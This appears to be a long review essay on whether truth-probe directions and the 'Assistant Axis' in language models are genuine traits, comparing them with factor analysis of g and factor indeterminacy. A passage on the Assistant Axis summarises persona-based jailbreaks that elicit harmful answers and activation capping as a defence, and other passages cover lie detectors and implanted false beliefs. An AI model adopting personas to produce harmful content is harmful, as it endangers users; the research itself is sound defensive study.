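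Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) argue for separate directions in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They trained probes on seven sets of questions to predict whether the model's own answer was right. Probes for three sets of general-knowledge questions transferred to one another, while those for biology and mathematics mostly did not. A probe trained on six sets together also lost much of its accuracy on the seventh, as did any weighted sum of probes trained on the six sets separately. These results are good evidence against one general factor for correct answers. They bear less directly on the work of Marks and Tegmark, whose models read statements instead of answering questions.

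Azizian and colleagues also point to low cosine similarities between their probes, and *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) finds no cosine similarity above 0.31 between three question sets in five models. But a probe can transfer even when the plain cosine is low. In Llama, the directions for definitional and empirical truth have a plain cosine near zero, yet a probe trained on definitional truth scores 0.99 on empirical truth.

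### From statements to exam questions

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found wider transfer in some models. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics, such as animals and chemical elements, and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B, but succeeded on four in Llama 3.1 8B and on all six in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers infer that more capable models have a more consistent truth direction. Their standard for success was low, though, since they counted any AUROC above 0.5.

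In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on simple statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", on exam and trivia questions, and on questions about a passage in the prompt. On the exam questions, they generally did better than probes trained on those questions. No factor model predicts this advantage, so the simple statements probably just provided cleaner training data. Bao and colleagues also sampled 20 answers to each trivia question and kept those that the probe classified as true, which raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 64%.

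A control experiment replaced the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random ones to check whether the probes could have created the truth direction themselves. Four kinds of probe then scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on statements about animals, compared with 1.0 for all four in the trained model. So the separation between true and false statements comes from what the model learned in training. The control doesn't show that the model learned truth, because a random network also lacks any representation of plausibility or of which words often occur together.

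### Layers, difficulty and instructions

A truth direction can generalize at one layer but not at another. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, from April 2026, trains probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on new statements of that kind. But between layers 4 and 10 it scored close to 0 on negated statements, so it ranked nearly all the false ones above the true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both.

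Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler had proposed an explanation in 2024. Let t_A be the difference of means for affirmative statements and t_N the one for negated statements. Then

t_A = t_G + t_P and t_N = t_G − t_P,

where t_G = (t_A + t_N)/2 is a general truth direction and t_P = (t_A − t_N)/2 is a polarity direction, along which truth reverses when the statement contains "not". This has the form of a bifactor model, except that both domains share one specific factor with opposite signs.

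In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements, t_A and t_N, had a cosine of −0.415 in a small Qwen model. If they are equally long, the general part they share accounts for only 29% of each one's squared length. Accordingly, t_A scored 0.981 on affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, while the general direction scored 0.954 on negated ones.

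The balance between the general and polarity directions changes with depth. In Llama, the polarity direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance at layer 7, and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%, and the general direction dominated in later layers. Their two-factor structure may therefore describe a stage of the computation rather than the whole model.

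The type and difficulty of the task also matter. *Testing the Limits* uses six kinds of statement about cities and three kinds of arithmetic. Truth becomes readable early for statements that need only recall, and much later for arithmetic and counting. This table shows how well probes did on some of the tasks.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Whether exactly two of two cities are in a country | The same task | About 1.0 |
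| Whether exactly two of two cities are in a country | Counting among five cities | 0.57 |
| Counting among five cities | The same task | 0.82 |
| One-step arithmetic | Recall about cities | 0.96 |
| Two-step arithmetic | Three-step arithmetic | Below 0.65 |

One-step arithmetic transfers to geography but counting cities does not, so the boundary doesn't follow subject matter. Most of the drop occurs when the list grows from two cities to three, where checking each city separately is no longer enough. The model may use a different truth direction for computed results, or it may often not have worked out the answer, which would leave little for a probe to detect. The study doesn't compare the probes with the model's own answers, so its results don't show which explanation is right.

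Instructions also change the directions. When the prompt asked "Is the following correct?" and ended with "Answer:", the probes for recall became almost perpendicular to those trained without the question. Differently worded requests to judge a statement gave similar directions. These requests also improved transfer from arithmetic to recall, which had been weak and rose to 0.96 for two-step arithmetic. Irrelevant prompts of the same length turned the directions less and didn't improve transfer, so the request to judge truth seems to have an effect beyond adding words.

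### What removing directions can show

To separate general from specific directions, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* removes them in stages:

1. Train a probe on all domains, remove the part of every activation that lies along its weight vector, and train another probe on what remains. Repeat this to get several general directions.
2. Do the same with smaller groups of domains, to remove what only some of them share.
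3. Train probes on each domain separately, again removing each direction before looking for the next.

The first general direction classified examples with accuracies from 85% to 100%, depending on the domain, and the next four also worked across domains. After the shared directions were gone, most single-domain directions worked well only at home. (The main text and the appendix disagree on how many directions were removed at the intermediate stages.)

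Finding five directions need not mean there are five factors. In the earlier example with truth z₁ and familiarity z₂, removing the probe's direction left (0.6z₁ + z₂)(0.6, 0.8). If z₁ is +1 or −1 and z₂ is Gaussian, a second probe can still classify 73% of statements correctly. The procedure has then found two perpendicular "truth directions", although there is only one truth variable. The order of removal also matters, because the first direction removed takes the shared information with it. Bifactor models have a similar problem. In *What Accounts for the Factors of Psychopathology?*, the general factor absorbed a specific factor so completely that none of the specific factor's three measures still loaded significantly on it.

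The study's other method, LEACE, avoids part of this problem. It removes the difference between the means of true and false statements, which takes only one dimension for a label with two values. Once the means are equal, a newly trained linear probe can't tell the two groups apart. Erasing one kind of truth reduced probes for that kind to chance, but probes trained on the other kinds stayed almost perfect in their own domains. If all five kinds had exactly the same direction, erasing one would have erased them all. But even a small difference in direction may be enough for the other kinds to survive. If two directions are 10 degrees apart, removing the first with a simple projection leaves 17% of the second one's length.

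Erasure also stopped some probes from transferring but left others intact. To explain this pattern, the study fits a model in which each possible group of domains can have its own shared subspace. The fitted model assigns the most capacity to groups of three to six domains. This estimate is fragile. With ten domains, the model would have 1,023 capacities and 5,120 probe weights to fit to about 600 measured scores, so the estimate depends heavily on the preference for few subspaces.

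*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* infers extra dimensions from the gap between the scores of its single axis and a full linear probe. On a mixture of two data sets, the axis scored 0.638 and the probe 0.841, a much larger gap than on well-known facts (0.938 against 0.989). But a linear probe also uses only one direction, so the gap doesn't measure how many truth directions there are. It shows that the leading axis of variation is a poor direction for reading truth from mixed material.

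Correlated group factors fit the results best. Truths that a model can recall form a close group, sycophantic lying is further away, and truth that requires several steps of computation is either separate or hard to read. A bifactor model is plausible within the first group, particularly for affirmative and negated statements in the middle layers. There is no good evidence yet of a general factor across all ten domains beyond the overlaps between groups.

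The steering results don't change this judgement. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering along the domain-specific directions raised the log-probability of correct answers relative to wrong ones by 0.05, while steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, and probe weights can be poor directions for steering.

### Truth, belief or common assertion

Even a perfectly general direction might represent what the model accepts or what people commonly assert, rather than what is true. Researchers can tell these apart only by testing statements on which they differ.

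| Statement | True | Accepted by the model | Commonly asserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A popular misconception that the model rejects | No | No | Yes |
| A fact that the model consistently gets wrong | Yes | No | Varies |
| A false claim that researchers trained the model to accept | No | Yes | Only in the added training text |

Most of the data sets described so far contain statements like the first, along with obviously false ones, so they can't be used to tell the three apart. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge this, and Bao and colleagues think their probes probably capture the overlap between fact and widely accepted belief. The toy model of Ravfogel and colleagues makes this plausible. It learned truth based on which statements appeared together, so widely repeated errors that appear among true statements could end up on the same side as the true ones.

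Some newer tests use statements on which truth and belief differ. *Social Priors* (2026) fits a truth direction to Qwen3-32B using statements about cities and Spanish words, then applies it to 15 versions of the model fine-tuned on texts describing different worlds. The direction still separated ordinary true and false statements, with a median AUROC of 0.96. In all 12 cases that could be tested, negating claims about the world a model was fine-tuned on lowered the readings along this direction, while negating claims about the other worlds raised them. This suggests that the direction follows what a model has learned to accept, whether or not it is true. The result doesn't separate acceptance from assertion, since the fine-tuning texts asserted those claims repeatedly.

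*Believe It or Not* (2025) likewise finds that truth probes often classify false facts implanted in a model as true. The evidence is weaker when the format changes, because the probes sometimes classified the false facts as true even before they were implanted.

There is some evidence that the truth direction does not track how commonly people assert a claim. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) looks at false claims that people believed in a particular era. The direction separating these claims from other falsehoods was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction. But people no longer commonly assert many of these claims, and the comparison again relies on a plain cosine.

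The word "belief" may also suggest something more stable than the direction represents. In *Not One Belief* (2026), the score of a probe fitted to Qwen2.5-7B's first answers followed whichever answer the model kept after the user's next message. The expectation-inverted results also suggest that the direction is unstable. When true statements are labelled as lies, a probe for literal truth should score near 0 and one for compliance with the prompt near 1. The score was about 0.55, which fits neither, so the request to pretend seems to have disrupted the reading.

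*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's default belief as the answer it consistently gives when acting as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. The study checks for consistency by sampling five answers to each question, then discards the questions the model gets wrong. This makes sense for testing lie detectors, but those are the questions on which a probe for truth and a probe for belief should disagree.

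## When a factor is taken for a real trait

A direction in a network's activations can correlate with a concept even if no single mechanism in the network produces that direction. Psychologists have argued for over a century about a similar question, whether g, Spearman's general factor of intelligence, reflects a single underlying cause.

Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others, and he concluded that g was the only thing the subjects had in common. If he was right, two subjects should stop correlating once we hold g fixed, and in his data they very nearly did. *g, a Statistical Myth* (Shalizi, 2007) recounts that in larger and more varied sets of tests, some correlations remained even with g held fixed. Later psychologists therefore kept g as the strongest of several factors, or as a factor that explains why the other factors correlate.

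### Thomson's many small causes

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson objected that test scores could fit a single factor without having a single cause. In his model, which Tredoux (2025) sets out and criticises, the mind has a large number N of small causes called "bonds". The correlations follow in a few steps:

1. The bonds are independent of each other, and each varies between people with variance one.
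2. Each test uses a random selection of bonds, and a person's score is the sum of those bonds. One test uses a share p of all the bonds, and another uses a share q.
3. The two scores have variances pN and qN.
4. By chance, the tests have about pqN bonds in common, so their covariance is about pqN.
5. Their correlation is therefore about pqN / √(pN × qN) = √(pq).

Suppose there are 1,000 bonds and two tests use 640 and 250 of them. The tests share about 160 bonds, so they correlate at about 160/√(640 × 250) = 0.4. A single factor with loadings of √0.64 = 0.8 and √0.25 = 0.5 gives the same correlation. Spearman's condition for four tests also holds, because r_ac × r_bd and r_ad × r_bc both equal the square root of the product of the four tests' shares of the bonds. The sum of all 1,000 bonds behaves like g too, since on average the tests don't correlate among people with the same sum.

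Shalizi simulated a version of this model with 1,000 people, 11 tests and 2,766 independent abilities. Every test could draw on 500 of these abilities, and each of the rest was specific to one test. Only three abilities were used in all 11 tests, yet one factor described 48% of the variance, with loadings from 0.42 to 0.96. The data also passed a standard statistical test of whether one factor is enough (p = 0.71). The 48% was a high result, as the average over 1,000 repetitions was 29%.

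Tredoux replies that Thomson only divided general ability into parts. He argues that any bond can contribute to any test, and that the shares p and q are simply g-loadings. This is a fair description of the mathematics, but the two theories still differ about the effects of a change. Changing one bond in Thomson's model would affect only the tests that use it, whereas changing g, if g is a single cause, would affect every test that loads on it.

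Correlations between scores can't show whether a factor is a real trait, but other evidence might. Shalizi points to studies of brain injuries, which have revealed many specific links between abilities that factor analysis had not predicted. He also doesn't regard Thomson's model as a serious theory of the mind, because it fits a single factor too well. The data he simulated from it passed a check for a single factor that real intelligence test scores fail.

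### Positive correlations always give a first component

Part of the evidence for g is guaranteed by algebra. If the weights in v have a total squared length of one, the variance of the weighted sum of test scores is

vᵀRv = 1 + 2 Σ vᵢvⱼrᵢⱼ,

where the sum runs over all pairs of different tests. Suppose that every correlation rᵢⱼ is positive but v has both positive and negative weights. If we make all the weights positive, no term gets smaller and at least one gets larger. The first principal component therefore can't have weights of both signs. It can't have a weight of zero either, because a small positive weight on that test would increase the variance. So whenever all the correlations are positive, every test loads positively on the first component, whatever caused the correlations.

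The size of this component depends largely on the average correlation. With k tests and an average correlation of r̄, it accounts for at least

(1 + (k − 1)r̄) / k

of the total variance. For ten tests with an average correlation of 0.3, that is 37%. Shalizi generated random tables of positive correlations for five variables, and a single factor described 47% of the variance on average. In his first table it described 56%, which rose to 68% when he dropped the variable that fitted worst. A psychologist who improves a set of tests in this way will make the general factor look stronger each time.

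Akbay, in *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, argues that the whole field developed in this circular way, because psychologists refined their tests and their idea of intelligence against each other with no independent benchmark. Early thermometers were also imperfect, but physicists improved them alongside a theory of what they measured.

However, positive correlations don't guarantee that one factor is enough. Suppose two verbal tests correlate at 0.64, two numerical tests also correlate at 0.64, and each verbal test correlates with each numerical test at 0.1. The first component weights all four tests equally and accounts for 46% of the variance. But Spearman's condition fails badly, since it requires 0.64 × 0.64, which is 0.41, to equal 0.1 × 0.1, which is 0.01. The useful evidence for a general factor is a good fit to this condition, and Thomson's model shows that even a good fit doesn't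 establish what causes the correlations.

### Gould's charge and Carroll's reply

In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the biologist Stephen Jay Gould accused Spearman and his followers of reification, which means treating a statistical summary as a real thing. He thought they had turned a vague social concept into an object with a place in the brain. He also argued that g, the general factor, could not be a real entity because rotating the axes can make it appear or disappear without losing any information.

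The psychologist Carroll (1995), in his commentary on *The Mismeasure of Man*, replied that factor analysts need not think of factors as things. A factor can be a "source of variance", or an abstraction like gravity or mass, and any claim that it is a cause is a hypothesis to test. He also thought Gould had misunderstood rotation. When Thurstone let his factors correlate, he came to accept a second-order g that explained their correlations. Carroll estimated that such a factor typically accounts for about half of the variance that a cognitive test shares with other tests.

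Carroll is right that rotation doesn't remove g. Rotating the axes moves the general factor into the correlations between the new factors, but the positive correlations between the tests remain. Gould knew this, and called second-order g a fancier way of saying that the tests correlate positively. Shalizi's argument is the stronger version of the objection because it doesn't depend on rotation.

Carroll's reply also doesn't account for Thomson's data, which were built without a common cause but still yield a general factor. Carroll points out that factor analysis can recover a general factor from artificial data that were built with one, and says that finding such a factor in real data is a reason to believe it exists there. The phrase "source of variance" makes it easy to miss that a general factor can appear without a common cause, since a source sounds like a cause.

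It helps to separate three claims that people often make together.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | The case of g |
|---|---|---|
| The factor summarises the scores | It describes much of their variance | Often about a third |
| The factor predicts something else | It goes with outcomes outside the tests | IQ scores go with grades and salaries to some degree |
| The factor causes the scores | Changing it changes them | Disputed, and nobody can change g directly |

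A factor can summarize data and predict outcomes without being a cause of either. Shalizi imagines a score that combines intelligence, physical fitness and good looks. It might predict success in life better than IQ alone, but few people would call it a trait.

### The Assistant Axis

Researchers can do more with a language model because they can change its activations. The Assistant Axis, which Lu, Gallagher and colleagues described in January 2026, is a good test of all three claims. It runs from roles such as ghost and bard to the models' ordinary assistant manner.

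To find it, Lu and colleagues wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles and combined them with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 responses per role from each of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. A language model judged whether each response played the role fully, played it partly while still identifying as an AI, or didn't play it at all. The researchers averaged the full and partial responses separately, so one role could give two vectors.

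The axis summarizes this set of roles well. It took 4 components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama to explain 70% of the variance between the roles' averages. The models seem to share one main axis, since the roles' positions on the first component correlated above 0.92 for every pair of models. But they agreed less on the next two components, so they don't share a whole system of personality. On the second component, Qwen and Llama correlated at 0.89, but Gemma's correlation with either was below 0.61. On the third, Qwen and Llama correlated at 0.56, and Gemma's component was nearly unrelated to theirs.

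The persona components also explained only 19% to 34% of the variance in activations on ordinary chat responses. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the text.

The axis also predicts some behaviour. In one experiment, Qwen was asked to play a role and answer a harmless question, and then received a harmful request in the second turn. The further its first response was from the assistant end, the more often it answered the second turn harmfully (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). But the particular role mattered too, since "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant end and the model gave harmful answers more often as the demon.

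The steering tests provide the causal evidence that is missing for g. Steering away from the assistant end made the models take on other identities more readily. When asked its name while playing a debugger, Qwen normally answered "Qwen", but under steering it claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with ten years' experience. Qwen tended to invent human identities and Gemma nonhuman ones, while Llama did both about equally. The far end of the axis seems to be a collection of alternatives to the assistant, so a name like "role-playing" makes it sound more uniform than it is.

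Steering in the other direction made the models safer. Lu and colleagues used 1,100 prompts that try to get harmful answers by giving the model a persona, and these succeeded 65% to 89% of the time without steering. Steering towards the assistant end reduced this rate significantly. They then tried a gentler method called activation capping, which replaces h with

h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0),

where v is the axis and τ is a minimum value. If an activation's projection on the axis falls below τ, the method raises it to τ, and otherwise it changes nothing. In Qwen and Llama this cut harmful responses by nearly 60% with no overall loss on four tests of ability. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the value of τ using these same tests, so the figure may be somewhat optimistic.

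### Would other roles give the same axis?

Carroll conceded that g depends on which tests are used, so a largely verbal set will give a g that leans towards verbal ability. The Assistant Axis similarly depends on which roles are used. Suppose fantastical roles, such as ghosts, differ from ordinary ones, such as consultants, by a distance d along one direction, and the roles also vary along a second direction with variance 0.1d². If half the roles are fantastical, the variance along the fantastical-ordinary direction is 0.5 × 0.5 × d² = 0.25d², so it becomes the first component. If only 5% are fantastical, that variance falls to 0.0475d² and the second direction becomes the first component instead. Ghosts and consultants still differ by the same distance, but that difference is no longer the "main axis" of personality.

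The agreement among the three models doesn't remove this worry, because all three used the same roles and questions. Lu and colleagues also tried 240 character traits instead of roles and found a similar first component, with traits like "calm" and "methodical" at one end and "flippant" and "bitter" at the other. This is useful evidence, but they made both lists with the help of the same language model. They acknowledge that their set of roles is probably incomplete.

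Using two vectors per role may also have strengthened the axis, because the judge sorted responses by whether the model still identified as an AI, which is close to what the axis is supposed to measure. Repeating the analysis with only the fully played roles would show how much of the variance along the first component, if any, comes from this sorting.

But the choice of roles doesn't explain everything. The researchers computed the components without the default assistant, then checked where it fell on each one. On a scale where the most extreme roles on each component are at 0 and 1, the assistant was 0.03 from one end of the first component and at least 0.27 from either end of each of the next nine. Algebra guarantees a first component, but it doesn't guarantee that the assistant will be near one end of it.

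### One cause or many features?

Thomson's model raises the possibility that the Assistant Axis is the sum of many small features, such as offering help, using a formal tone and identifying as an AI. His calculation doesn't carry over directly, because if 20 such features have equal variance, don't correlate, and have directions at right angles, each accounts for 5% of the variance and there is no main axis. If every pair instead correlates at 0.3 across roles, the first component has a variance of 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7 out of 20, or 33.5%, and each of the others has 3.5%.

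Many small features could therefore produce the axis if roles tend to change them together. A model playing a pirate, for example, drops the formal tone, the offers of help and the AI identity all at once. A single mechanism in the network could cause this, or the features could be separate but correlated because of how people write pirates.

Steering along the axis can't distinguish these cases, just as adding a little to each of Thomson's bonds would raise every test score even though the bonds are independent. A better experiment would change one feature at a time.

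In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) did something close to this with SAE features in Gemma-3-4B. They compared the model's responses as an assistant, as one of four personas (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and as the author of a story. From tens of thousands of active features, they kept those that distinguished these settings and had a consistent effect when used for steering. This left 108 features at an early layer, 225 at a middle layer and 196 at a later one.

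Only a few of these features brought out the assistant (eight, five and two at the three layers). Some made the model stop playing the persona and comment on how it would play the persona. Others kept the persona's identity but added assistant-like habits, such as repeatedly offering to help. Just under half of the remaining features made the text more vivid or changed its tone or subject matter. The rest affected things like punctuation and grammar, reflected emotions in the data, or had no single clear effect.

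These results favour several separable parts over a single assistant trait, since the model can have the assistant's habits without its identity. But Danilov and colleagues also found features that seem to switch the model between detached and immersed generation, and they think this switch is related to drift along the Assistant Axis. A few shared controls may therefore explain part of the correlation. The study covers only four personas and mainly one small model, and SAE features may themselves be combinations of smaller units.

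### Meaningful names for random numbers

Everyone in these debates also relies on naming factors, and people are good at finding names. *On the Interpretation of Factor Analysis* (Armstrong and Soelberg, 1968) presented a study in which 50 employees rated their supervisors on 20 traits. Armstrong and Soelberg ran PCA, kept the components with eigenvalues above 1, and rotated them. The nine factors explained 71% of the variance and were easy to name. One had high loadings for warm, active, enthusiastic and ambitious, so they called it "social leadership". Another had high loadings for responsible, insensitive and undemocratic, and they called it "fascism".

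The ratings were random numbers, and the researchers had attached the trait names before the analysis. With so few raters, pairs of unrelated traits often correlate at 0.14 or more by chance. The largest eigenvalue expected from noise alone is about (1 + √(20/50))² = 2.7, so a cutoff of 1 was bound to keep factors that were only noise.

Armstrong and Soelberg complained that published work often lacked the safeguards one could expect of a careful researcher, such as a larger sample and a better cutoff. Of the 46 factor-analytic papers they examined in six journals, 30 gave no measure of reliability, and 21 gave no measure of validity either. They recommended three checks: analysing random halves of the data separately, writing down the expected factors in advance, and running the same analysis on random numbers.

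Any of these checks would probably have exposed the "fascism" factor, but a factor can pass them all and still have no single cause. Thomson's false g, for example, reappears in new samples, matches what Spearman predicted, and is far stronger than chance.

### Plausible explanations of random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar check on SAEs. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Some copies kept the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens), while others had random ones. As a further control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token never had the same vector twice.

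A language model explained 100 features from each SAE, based on the texts that activated each feature most. It then used each explanation to judge whether highlighted words in other passages activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while those for the noise control were near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models.

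In one example, a feature in an untrained network responded to the word "papers", and its explanation was correct. Another feature, in a network with random weights, responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving" and "Tony Stark". Its explanation was about people or entities with authority over something, which sounds meaningful but misses the simple pattern. A random network still gives the same word a similar vector each time, so an SAE can find features for single words even if the network has learned nothing.

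Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random networks when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, so they don't conclude that SAEs find nothing in trained models. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, and some features responded to many different words and still had accurate explanations. In random models, the features that were easy to explain mostly responded to one or a few words. Earlier studies also found clear differences between trained and random networks, in one-layer language models and in chess-playing models. The problem is therefore mainly with average explanation scores, in which a feature for "papers" counts as much as one for an abstract idea.

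Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model alone and restricted what the SAE could learn. In one version the feature directions stayed at their random starting values. In a "soft-frozen" version, each direction could move only as long as its cosine similarity with its starting value was at least 0.8. These restricted SAEs came close to ordinary ones on several measures:

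| Measure | Restricted SAEs | Ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of explanations | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts with few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Despite its name, a soft-frozen SAE can learn a lot. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that starting value. By comparison, in a space of 2,304 dimensions, like that of the Gemma model in this study, the closest of 73,728 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.09 with a chosen target.

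Their test on artificial data is harder to dismiss, because the true features were known. Four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of those features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

### What a null control can exclude

A null control removes something the researcher thinks is necessary for a result. If the result survives, it isn't good evidence for the researcher's claim, though the claim may still be true. For instance, when random networks also get high explanation scores, those scores don't show that an SAE has found learned concepts, though it may have found some. If the result disappears, as it did for truth probes on random weights, training made a difference, but we still don't know which learned property the probe's direction represents.

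The choice of control therefore depends on the rival explanation. Random numbers test whether chance could produce a factor, and Thomson's simulated abilities test whether many causes could. Chance is unlikely to explain the Assistant Axis, because each role has up to 1,200 responses. The axis could more plausibly reflect the different words that bards and consultants use. Lu and colleagues had the base version of Gemma, which has no assistant training, read responses written by the assistant version. The two versions' first components had a cosine of 0.93. The axis may already exist before assistant training, or both versions may have been reacting to the same differences in the text.

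Running the same texts through a network with random weights would help separate these explanations. If bards and consultants still ended up at opposite ends of the first component, the component would be weak evidence for a learned persona axis. Differences in wording alone still couldn't explain the steering results, in which adding a vector to a model's activations makes it give up its identity.

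## What stays undetermined after the axes are fixed

Even if a psychologist knows every loading exactly and has settled on the axes, the factor itself can remain ambiguous, because different variables can have the same loadings and fit the same model. Psychologists call this factor indeterminacy. Switching from one of these variables to another changes each person's score on the factor but, unlike rotation, leaves the loadings the same.

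### Wilson's objection to Spearman

*Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) traces the problem to the American mathematician Edwin Bidwell Wilson, who raised it in a review of Spearman's 1927 book *The Abilities of Man*. Wilson also tried to explain it to Spearman at a dinner at Harvard, but neither Spearman nor the other guests could follow him.

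The simplest form of the objection comes from counting unknowns. Ann has four test scores, and the model explains them with six unobserved numbers: her standing on two factors and the leftover part of each score. Four equations can't determine six unknowns. With p tests and m factors, each person always has m more unknowns than equations, so testing more people doesn't help.

In the 1930s H. T. H. Piaggio split Spearman's g into a part that the tests determine and a part that they leave open. Guttman later extended the result to several correlated factors and measured how different two versions of a factor can be. For a single factor, let ξ̂ be the best linear estimate from the test scores, and let ρ be its correlation with the factor. The estimate has a variance of only ρ², whereas the factor should have a variance of one. To make up the difference, take any variable s that has mean zero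 and variance one and doesn't correlate with any of the tests. Then define

ξ′ = ξ̂ + √(1 − ρ²) s and ξ″ = ξ̂ − √(1 − ρ²) s.

Both have variance ρ² + (1 − ρ²) = 1. Both correlate with every test exactly as the factor should, because s adds nothing to those correlations. The leftover parts of the scores also behave as the model requires. So ξ′ and ξ″ are equally good versions of the factor, and their correlation with each other is

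ρ² − (1 − ρ²) = 2ρ² − 1.

No two versions can have a lower correlation than this. If p tests all have the same loading a, then ρ² = pa² / (1 + (p − 1)a²). For loadings of 0.6 this gives:

| Number of tests | Correlation of the estimate with the factor, ρ | Lowest correlation between two versions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Even a correlation of 0.73 allows two versions of the factor that are almost unrelated. The verbal factor in the simplified four-test example, with two loadings of 0.8, is somewhat better determined, but two versions of it could correlate at only 0.56.

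The variable s can be anything that the tests don't predict. If shoe size doesn't correlate with any of the six tests in the second row, we can use it as s, and one version of the factor will correlate with shoe size at 0.48 and another at −0.48. Someone with an estimated score of 0.5 and feet one standard deviation larger than average scores 0.98 on the first version and 0.02 on the second. Nobody would propose the first version as a theory of verbal ability, but nothing in the model rules it out. Peeters concludes that the loadings and factor correlations can't strictly determine what a factor means.

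### One uncertain variable or many variables

In the 1980s the statistician David Bartholomew argued that this was an ordinary case of uncertainty. He treated a factor as a random variable. A person's test scores then give a probability distribution over its values, called the posterior distribution. With six tests and an estimate of 0.5, this distribution has a standard deviation of 0.48, so a 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 1.4. On this view, psychologists should report the interval, and no further puzzle remains.

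Michael Maraun disagreed in a 1996 article, published with several replies in a special issue of *Multivariate Behavioral Research*. He held that the model's equations are the only criterion for being a common factor. If infinitely many variables satisfy them, there are infinitely many common factors, and it is a mistake to speak of one factor whose value is uncertain. He thought the posterior view brought in ideas about hidden causes that the equations don't contain. According to one reply, if indeterminacy is a reason to discard the factor model, it is also a reason to discard almost all the technology of psychological measurement. That reply's solution was to define a factor by a whole domain of possible tests, of which any actual set is a sample.

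Peeters agrees with Bartholomew that the uncertainty needs measuring, but doesn't think measuring it solves the problem. The most plausible scores, ξ̂, don't satisfy the model that produced them. They have too little variance to be the factor, and they correlate with the leftover parts, whereas under the model the factor is uncorrelated with them.

The two sides seem to answer different questions. When Thurstone measured boxes, each box had a real height, so at most one version of the "height" factor could be the height, and an interval would describe how well the measurements revealed it. In data simulated from Thomson's many small causes, the same calculation gives the same kind of interval, though there is no single common cause for it to describe. Bartholomew's method assumes that there is a real variable whose value is uncertain. *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes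 in Factor Analysis* (2016) criticizes the usual practice, often built into statistical software, of ignoring the most difficult kinds of uncertainty in the model.

### When indeterminacy disappears

The table suggests that using more tests would reduce the indeterminacy. Piaggio had already shown that the undetermined part of g vanishes as the number of tests goes to infinity. In June 2026 Peeters proved the same for any number of correlated factors, provided the loadings are identified. The proof doesn't assume that the factors or scores are Gaussian.

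With one factor and uncorrelated leftover parts, it is easy to see why more tests help:

1 − ρ² = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ aⱼ²/ψⱼ),

where aⱼ is the loading of test j and ψⱼ is its unique variance. Each test with a loading of 0.6 adds 0.36/0.64, or about 0.56, to the sum. The sum therefore grows without limit, and 1 − ρ² shrinks to zero.

But adding tests helps only if the new tests carry enough information about the factor. If the tests contribute 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the sum never reaches 1, so ρ² stays below 0.5 and two versions of the factor can be uncorrelated however many tests there are. Peeters excludes such cases by requiring the nonzero loadings to stay above some minimum relative to the unique variance. Peeters also requires the number of factors to stay finite and each factor to affect a fixed share of the variables as more variables are added.

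Peeters also connects indeterminacy to a problem in variational autoencoders, which are networks that compress an input into a probability distribution over a few latent variables and then rebuild the input from them. The problem, called posterior collapse, occurs when the distribution is the same for every input, so the latent variables carry no information about the input. In the factor model, this corresponds to ρ = 0, where the formula gives −1 and two versions of the factor can be exact opposites. Peeters prefers the name "latent variable collapse" and regards it as the extreme case of factor indeterminacy.

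Other researchers have blamed collapse on the training objective, poor optimisation or overly flexible decoders. Peeters shows that a linear model can collapse even when its posterior is computed exactly, so none of these causes is necessary, though they may still matter in nonlinear networks. Peeters extends the argument to deep models with a thought experiment in which each higher layer has fewer variables below it to determine its values.

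### Do activations meet the conditions?

Peeters assumes fewer than half as many factors as variables. Superposition violates this assumption because there are more features than coordinates, even though an activation with 4,096 coordinates has far more variables than any set of mental tests and a concept direction usually involves many of them.

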